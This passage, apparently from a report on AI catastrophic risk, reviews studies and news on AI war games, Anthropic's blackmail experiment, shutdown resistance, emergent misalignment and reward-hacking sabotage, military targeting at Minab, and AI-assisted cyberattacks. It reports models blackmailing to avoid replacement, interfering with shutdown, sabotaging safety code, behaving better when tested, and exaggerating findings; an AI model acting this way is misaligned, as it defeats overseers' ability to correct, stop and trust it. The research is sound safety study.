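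GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons readily. In one game, after 18 turns of restraint, it ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned these strikes into an attack on cities.

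None of the models ever chose any of the eight available concessions, including proposing a ceasefire, even when they were losing. Their most conciliatory action was returning their forces to the starting position, which they chose 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. They did sometimes become less violent from one turn to the next. They never told an opponent that an accidental escalation had been an accident, although their instructions suggested considering it, and opponents who saw these accidents took them for aggression.

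### What the games show about real advice

The game's rules explain much of this. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game at once. Threats against cities had their full effect only after someone used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. An all-out attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched on the same turn, so a country that attacked alone could win. In a real war, the victim's submarines might well destroy the attacker afterwards.

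The briefings also encouraged nuclear use. The one for the first-strike scenario told the players that "success requires decisive nuclear action", and another warned that defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of the country's leaders. Both scenarios had deadlines, and Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect on GPT-5.2 from that of the threat of annihilation. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a deadline game about mining rights, where much less was at stake.

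Some of what looks like personality may be role-play. Payne quotes Gemini describing its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool it used on purpose, but that phrase comes almost unchanged from the profile of the leader it was playing.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that each model played both countries and kept its distinctive style on either side. He adds that models imitating the Cold War should have been careful, since its leaders never used nuclear weapons against each other. His reply is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show how aggressive any of them would be under other rules, because they all played a game that rewarded escalation.

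In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, describe a small test of different rules. They let AI players set their own aims in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. When that side was instead given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They do not claim to have settled the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and their players could also write their own moves instead of picking from a list.

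Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the models' escalation to the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat. The two explanations are compatible, since a model could learn about escalation from its training texts and escalate only in games where it has a reason to.

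GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour varied widely. In Payne's tournament, it reached the level of limited nuclear strikes in 64 percent of games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so a nuclear strike guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 recommended a strike in at least 93 percent of runs under every condition. But when *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked for advice on 76 crises with no points to win, it chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time. The scenarios differed in many other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a single figure for how often "AI" uses nuclear weapons means very little.

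Of these studies, Jensen and colleagues' is the closest to how a government might consult a model. International relations experts wrote the scenarios, real countries took the leading role, and eight models from American and Chinese companies answered every question five times. All eight nearly always avoided nuclear use but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model. The format was artificial because the models had to choose from five options and could not ask for more information or suggest private talks. The study also had no human experts answer the same questions for comparison.

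The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent it sometimes recommended a nuclear option and sometimes a non-nuclear one. Nuclear options were about three times as common when the model was advising North Korea as when it was advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in policy. The language a model reasons in can also change its recommendation. Touchent tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a scenario where its side was already winning. The model recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

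These findings matter even if no model is put in charge of missiles. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. An official who asks a model a question only once will not see that it might have answered differently a minute later. A model that regularly lists a nuclear threat among the reasonable options could also make such threats seem more normal.

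*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that highly capable AI could also help leaders in a crisis by showing them where escalation tends to get out of control. None of these experiments has tested the most important question, whether human leaders make better or worse decisions after hearing a model's advice. Even if the advice made nuclear war more likely, the RAND team's analysis suggests that some people would probably survive such a war, so the war games are evidence about the risk of a global catastrophe and have little bearing on extinction.

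### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known test of obedience is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). Researchers gave a model control of an email account at a fictional company, along with a goal such as promoting American industry. The emails showed that an executive with different goals planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. The model could let the replacement go ahead or try to blackmail him.

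Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In another version, the executive shared the model's goals and the model's job was to help with the changeover. No model blackmailed him, although the affair was still in the emails. Either a conflict of goals or the threat of replacement was enough to make some models misbehave. Telling the models not to harm people or exploit personal information reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

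According to a version of Anthropic's account included in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested were willing to do something harmful, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside the laboratory.

The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived, because the emails contained little except a threat and the means of removing it, which made the expected next step easy to guess. Anthropic acknowledged that it had put an unnatural amount of important information side by side and had left the models few good alternatives. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticize such research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare it to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied too much on striking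 anecdotes and read human motives into what the animals did.

One of Anthropic's results makes it less likely that the models were just acting out a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. If it were acting out a story, one would expect more blackmail in the runs where it recognized the test. However, what a model writes about its situation is an imperfect guide to how it reached its decision.

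The same result makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released three months later, hardly ever misbehaved in these scenarios but often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, it misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. The newer model may be better behaved, but part of its improvement may come from recognizing that it is being tested. Later models may also have been trained on accounts of the experiment, which is now famous.

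### Refusing to shut down

The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter and colleagues at the research group Palisade, tested for this behaviour. They gave 13 models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a program that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

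Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown program to finish their tasks. The highest rate was 97 percent, even with an explicit instruction not to interfere. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the study's results varied widely, and that most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

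The models may also have been confused about what people wanted, since they were told both to finish the problems and to let the program run. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, repeated an early version of the experiment but told the models clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared. Schlatter and colleagues also found that the wording mattered a great deal. Oddly, models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown came in the developer's standing instructions than when it came from the user. Confusion about which instruction had priority might explain that difference, but a drive to survive would not.

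This makes the result less sinister, but a machine that keeps running because it misunderstood an order to stop can still do harm, and people don't always give clear orders in an emergency. A clearer instruction is an easy remedy for misunderstanding, but it would not work on a system that understood the order and had decided to ignore it. These experiments don't show that any current model does this.

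*Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates three claims: that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will also do so unless people intervene, and that future systems will resist when the result would be an existential catastrophe. Schlatter and colleagues' results support the first claim and make the second more plausible. The third needs a different kind of evidence, because a model that skips a shutdown to finish some maths problems might still stop if it understood that continuing would kill people.

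### Bad habits that spread

The blackmail and shutdown experiments test models as their developers released them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) examined how easily further training could make a model misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the programmer did not disclose to the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming.

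On a set of eight questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. These answers included malicious advice and the claim that AI should enslave humans. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the researchers used secure code, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of quietly harming the person who asked for help.

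In a later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, a more capable model gave misaligned answers in as many as half of cases. OpenAI researchers found that a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse the effect.

No company would deliberately train a commercial model this way, and saying that AI should rule the world is very different from trying to make it happen. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025) partly addresses both objections. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from the company's real training process. Once the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable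 in this setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour, even though it still cheated.

These results are the best experimental support so far for the premise that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. Nobody predicted that training a model on bad code would change its answers about humanity. The results are weaker evidence that the resulting goals would be stable or well organized, because the retrained GPT-4o gave normal answers most of the time, which would be unexpected from a machine with a settled plan.

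### Could current systems escape control?

All three kinds of obedience experiment show that a behavior can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, that one task in a million creates a serious conflict between the agent's goal and its instructions, and that agents misbehave in 1 percent of those conflicts. There would be about one case of misbehavior a day. A company might therefore see real incidents even if its models did well in nearly every test. Such incidents needn't be existential, since each might be small and easy to stop.

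The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The experiments in this section don't contradict that. A model that sends a threatening email in a fictional company has shown a worrying tendency, but not an ability to keep evading the control of the people who run its computers.

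However, the report assessed the models of its time, and much more capable ones have appeared since. Agents have attacked real computer systems without anyone telling them to. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are getting harder to oversee. Both developments make the report's judgement less reassuring, though as far as the public record shows, people have been able to stop the agents that attacked systems.

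The judgement probably still holds for permanent loss of control. No publicly known system could keep its own data centres and power supply running without people, one of the four things RAND says an AI system would need to cause extinction. But the report's definition also covers cases in which people could regain control only at extreme cost. These are harder to rule out, because an agent could cause them without outlasting humanity, and outside researchers cannot test the strongest models, which companies have not released.

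## Observation: AI in war

The war games put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In real wars, AI mostly has a narrower role, helping officers find targets and decide which to attack first. The best-documented example is the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026.

### How Maven proposes a target

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for spotting militants' hideouts in drone footage. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the software now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. An officer can then click on a target, and the software proposes which unit should strike it, from which direction and with which weapon. Cameron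 Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said commanders would otherwise have to consult eight or nine systems.

In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude. According to Klare, commanders can ask the combined system for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance, and after an attack it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, in which it scans and summarizes documents and Maven suggests the targets. The system's details are secret, and both accounts could be true if they describe different parts of it.

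Human commanders order strikes, not the software, and officers are supposed to review every target first. For fixed sites such as bases, most of the work happens years before a war. Thousands of people study satellite photographs and other intelligence to build target lists, which military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last day or two before a strike. Commanders can also ask for "vetting", a check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate.

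The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These numbers don't prove that the reviews were careless. If one person spent two hours reviewing each of 1,000 targets, the work would take 250 people one eight-hour shift, which the US military could manage. It matters more whether the reviewers have up-to-date information and feel free to disagree with the software. But the number of targets makes some mistakes likely. If one target in a thousand were wrong, a campaign of this size would hit 13 wrong places.

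### The school in Minab

On the first day, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. When the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began calling parents to collect their children. Many children were still waiting when at least two missiles hit the building shortly after 11 a.m.

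Most of the dead were children. The reported death toll has changed several times. Iranian state media soon settled on 168, while many early articles gave 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the figure to 156, including a fetus. The best count is probably by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths. Its researchers searched dozens of sources, reconstructed family trees and identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A United Nations fact-finding mission reached the same two numbers. The figure of 168 is still used, and Iran's footballers wore pins reading "#168" when they arrived at the World Cup.

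The building had once been part of the base. Iran fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, which included photographs of the children.

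An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry. The Decoder, summarizing a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database's replacement is years behind schedule.

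Other checks might have caught the error. Congress had created an office to reduce civilian casualties, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff heavily. A former official from the office told the Associated Press that the cuts ended its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places the military must not strike. It is unclear whether anyone asked for the optional vetting. In July an official described failures that went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps, KEYT reported.

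### What investigators concluded about AI

Accounts of AI's role have changed since the spring. In March, officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. Albergotti, whose sources agreed, argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

Later reporting gives AI a larger role. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. They also said some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes their account and adds that no civilian-harm specialist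 assessed the site beforehand.

These sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October. Still, the sources' account is the most detailed so far, and it is compatible with the earlier ones. The software passed on a mistake that people had made years before, and a recommendation from Maven may have made it look like new intelligence.

The retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision. He is very probably right, but that is little evidence of how carefully that person checked.

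According to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or accidental damage from the attack on the base. This does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission as calling the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" and accusing the United States of recklessness. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The US government rejects the report. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was responsible, though the head of Central Command has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

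### Misuse, accident or human error?

The evidence suggests that nobody meant to bomb a school in Minab, which would make the bombing an accident rather than misuse. But it happened during a deliberate attack, and any recklessness would still deserve serious blame. There is no sign that Maven was misaligned. As far as anyone has shown, it worked as its designers intended but used a false record.

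The same thing could have happened without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. AI probably added speed and misplaced trust. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. People tend to accept what a machine recommends, which researchers call "automation bias", and officers who have only minutes are more likely to do so.

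There is little evidence so far that AI makes targeting more accurate, as some people hope it will. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined American strikes in Somalia, where the Pentagon introduced Maven's software in December 2017, and found no sign that the software reduced civilian harm. According to the article's subtitle, harm increased. But the United States keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so it is hard to tell whether Maven caused the increase.

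A clearer case comes from a 2019 raid in Syria, in which Maven detected a vehicle that American soldiers had missed, and helicopters fired on it. A survivor said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim.

Since Minab, Palantir and the military have made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. But it still cannot correct the official database by itself, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This keeps people in charge of the records, but an error can remain until somebody fixes it by hand.

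### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. Maven is not one, but some drones in Ukraine come close. Both sides jam radio signals, so a pilot may choose a target and let the drone fly the last stretch by itself.

Letting the drone choose its target as well is harder. A Ukrainian developer quoted by Air Force Times said that automatic targeting finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. According to 2024 Pentagon figures in the same article, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software has probably improved since then, but an army that relied on such a system alone would have killed many people by mistake.

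The main controversy over military AI in Gaza is about its use to identify people as targets. In 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 percent of the time. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, human approval of each attack provided little protection against the program's errors.

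Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a convention that works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution supporting further talks, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, but none was in place when that year began.

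Companies have tried to set limits too. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Klare reports that the military then barred Anthropic and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October).

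A court majority upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, accepting the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

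A company's conditions offer limited protection if the government can go to a competitor. The security argument can also conflict with safety. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that can alter its software during a war, but the developer might need that ability to fix a model that started to misbehave.

### How military AI could lead to a nuclear war

Nothing described so far could end humanity. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke (2022) consider two ways military AI might do far greater damage. One is mass killing by swarms of autonomous weapons. They think this is unlikely in the near term because limited production and high costs make swarms a poor alternative to existing weapons of mass destruction. Killing a tenth of the world's population with one drone per victim would take about 800 million drones,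 and Ukraine, one of the largest producers, makes several million a year.

They are more worried about the combination of AI and nuclear weapons. Even without launching a weapon, AI could give leaders bad information, put them under pressure to act quickly, or help an enemy attack the computers that control nuclear forces.

False warnings of nuclear attack are much older than modern AI. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command, and the computers showed a large Soviet attack. Other sensors detected nothing, and officers recognized the mistake within minutes.

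The best-known case is the Soviet alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983, when a satellite warning system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he thought an enemy launching a real attack would sensibly use far more than five missiles, a judgment about strategy that satellites could not measure. He also did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The common claim that he saved the world is probably an exaggeration, because he had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

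AI might have prevented that alarm by recognizing the reflections. An intercontinental missile takes only about half an hour to arrive, and AI could give leaders more of that time to think by analysing warnings faster. However, nobody can train a warning system on real nuclear missile attacks, because there haven't been any.

A more accurate system could increase the danger if people trusted it too much. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and officers catch 99 percent of them. The chance that a false alarm gets past them is 1 percent a year. A better system produces one false alarm every ten years, but officers have come to rely on it and catch only half, so the chance rises to 5 percent a year.

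Targeting mistakes could also start a nuclear crisis. In 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases did not have the embassy's new address. The error was much like the one at Minab. Crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings in China, but the two governments did not fight.

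American and Chinese leaders might find it harder to stay calm if their countries were already at war. If an American missile destroyed a Chinese nuclear site by mistake, China could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm it. Software would be proposing new targets every few minutes, so neither side would have long to find out what had happened. The models in Payne's war games also treated accidents as aggression, though real leaders could call each other to check.

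### Finding the submarines

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could still retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines make retaliation possible because they are hard to find. AI might make them easier to find by picking out faint patterns in large amounts of sonar and satellite data. It could also help track missiles that some countries move around on trucks.

An attacker would need to find almost all of these weapons. If a country has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all four is only about 66 percent. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of nuclear warheads, so no sensible government would take that risk.

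But the technology can be dangerous even if it works imperfectly. Geist and Lohn (2018), in the RAND report *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, point out that a country may act on what it believes an opponent's AI can do. A government that thought its submarines could be found might plan to launch as soon as it received a warning, before it could lose them. That would make a false alarm like Petrov's much more dangerous, even if the submarines were actually safe.

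### Promises of human control

The most direct danger would be an AI system with authority to launch nuclear weapons, but no country is known to have built one. The closest precedent is Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker had to approve the launch, and Russia reportedly keeps the system in service.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, Congress wrote into law a policy that AI should not undermine the need for human action in carrying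 out a president's nuclear decisions. Russia has not made an equally clear promise.

These pledges are useful because they rule out the worst arrangement, and governments give up little by making them. But they are hard to verify, since no country lets its rivals inspect the software in its command centres. Most cover only the final decision, so AI can still shape everything that leads up to it. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US nuclear forces, said that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Much the same rule applied to the strike on Minab, where a human was supposed to decide but the information was wrong.

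The American pledge is stronger than most because it also covers the information a president receives. But it could still let an officer pass on a machine's warning after a few seconds' thought. A better rule might require a second source of evidence that doesn't depend on the same software, such as the ground radar in Petrov's case.

The steps from today's military AI to an existential catastrophe have very different kinds of support:

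| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI helps commanders choose targets in a major war | Observed in Iran |
| Officers trust its recommendations too much | Reported by anonymous sources in the US and Israel |
| A targeting mistake kills many civilians | Observed at Minab, and in earlier wars without AI |
| A computer wrongly warns of a nuclear attack | Observed in 1979 and 1983, without modern AI |
| AI lets one country destroy another's nuclear forces, or makes the other fear that it can | Inferred |
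| A mistake involving AI starts a nuclear war | Inferred |
| The war causes extinction or a permanent collapse | Inferred, and RAND thinks some people would probably survive |

No case in the lower rows has been observed, but this is only mildly reassuring, because there would be no evidence that AI could help start a nuclear war until it had done so.

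## Observation: AI in cyberattacks directed by people

Few countries can run an air campaign like the one against Iran, but anyone with a computer can attempt a cyberattack, which means breaking into or disabling other people's computers. In some incidents AI agents attacked systems without orders, but in the rest people still choose the victims, so those attacks are clear cases of misuse.

### What AI contributes

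An attack usually goes through several stages, and AI can help with all of them:

| Stage | What the attacker has to do | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | choose victims and learn about their computers and staff | reads far more than a person could, and writes convincing messages in any language |
| Entry | find a weakness in the software, or fool an employee | checks every possible weakness without getting tired |
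| Exploration | work out what is on an unfamiliar network | sorts through large amounts of material quickly |
| Theft or damage | copy data, steal money or disable machines | picks out the most valuable data |

None of these tasks is new. AI mainly changes how much an attack costs, how long it takes, how many attacks one person can attempt and how much that person needs to know.

The change in cost matters even if AI is no better than a human hacker, since many companies have been safe only because attacking them was unprofitable. Suppose an attempt to break into a small company costs $5,000 of a skilled person's time, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and a success earns $100,000. The average attempt brings in $1,000, for a loss of $4,000. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $50 with the same chance of success, the average profit is $950.

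Attackers also need less skill. Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world’s biggest AI risk review*, a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not build their own.

### From one campaign to a wave

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) was the first detailed account of an attack run mostly by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen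 data for removal. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that the hackers got into only a small number of the organizations.

Some security researchers criticized Anthropic's account because it did not name the victims or include the technical traces that would have helped other companies look for the same hackers, so outsiders could not check it. Critics also suspected marketing, since an AI company benefits if people think its product is powerful. In Ars Technica, the researcher Dan Tentler doubted that hackers could get the models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic also had to correct an early statement that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, when it had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

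The figure of 80 to 90 percent can also mislead. The hackers still made the most important decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in, and they had to check Claude's work because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. After the events of 2026, it is hard to doubt that an AI agent could do most of the work in such a campaign, but the complaint about missing evidence still seems fair.

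In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported", as quoted by TechInformed. During long operations, models lost track of what they were doing, issued irrelevant commands and could not recover from simple errors without human help. According to Inside Privacy, AI made the most difference in the preparatory stages. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers could already use AI to find weaknesses and needed less expertise.

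In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that companies were finding far more flaws in their software, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attacks may have increased very quickly, or officials may have needed time to recognize them.

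The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free software that directs AI agents through an attack, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex gets the most attention of these programs. Its developers intended it for authorized security tests, but criminals and state-sponsored groups have both used it, and attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October.

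Artex also shows that withdrawing a tool after its release helps little. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the program came out in July, attackers were abusing it within weeks, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A survey of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers.

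On December 5 the FBI warned that hackers had been running largely automated campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. The title of its notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026), could easily mislead readers. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the bureau now says "super intelligence" where others say AI because a Trump administration executive order requires it. Nobody has found hackers using superintelligence in the usual sense, and people still chose the targets and supervised the tools. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many attacks there had been.

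### The Binance theft

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. It was probably the largest theft in history. People disagree about how much AI contributed.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes Binance's own investigation, which traced the attack back to June. An employee trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered program instead. The company noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on its digital wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters and gave another engineer a fake job interview with a test assignment that contained malicious code. In October, they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach more engineers' computers.

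Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, concluded that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now", in an interview quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagrees. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that apart from using Binance's own AI tool, the hackers relied on familiar tricks, and "none of it required a model".

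Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, takes a position between them. He finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. Speed is weak evidence because ordinary software is also fast. The thieves moved the money through about 12,000 wallets in about 40,000 transactions, and the co-founder of Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, thought this was probably conventional automation under human supervision. Segal has the better case on the public evidence, and Zhao has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that the attackers had a powerful new tool.

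Binance reopened within days and covered its customers' losses. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Roberts and Greig, 2026) reports that other companies froze between $2.5 billion and $3 billion of the stolen money. The theft may still make the world more dangerous. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Greig that North Korea uses stolen money to pay for weapons of mass destruction.

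### What defenders gain

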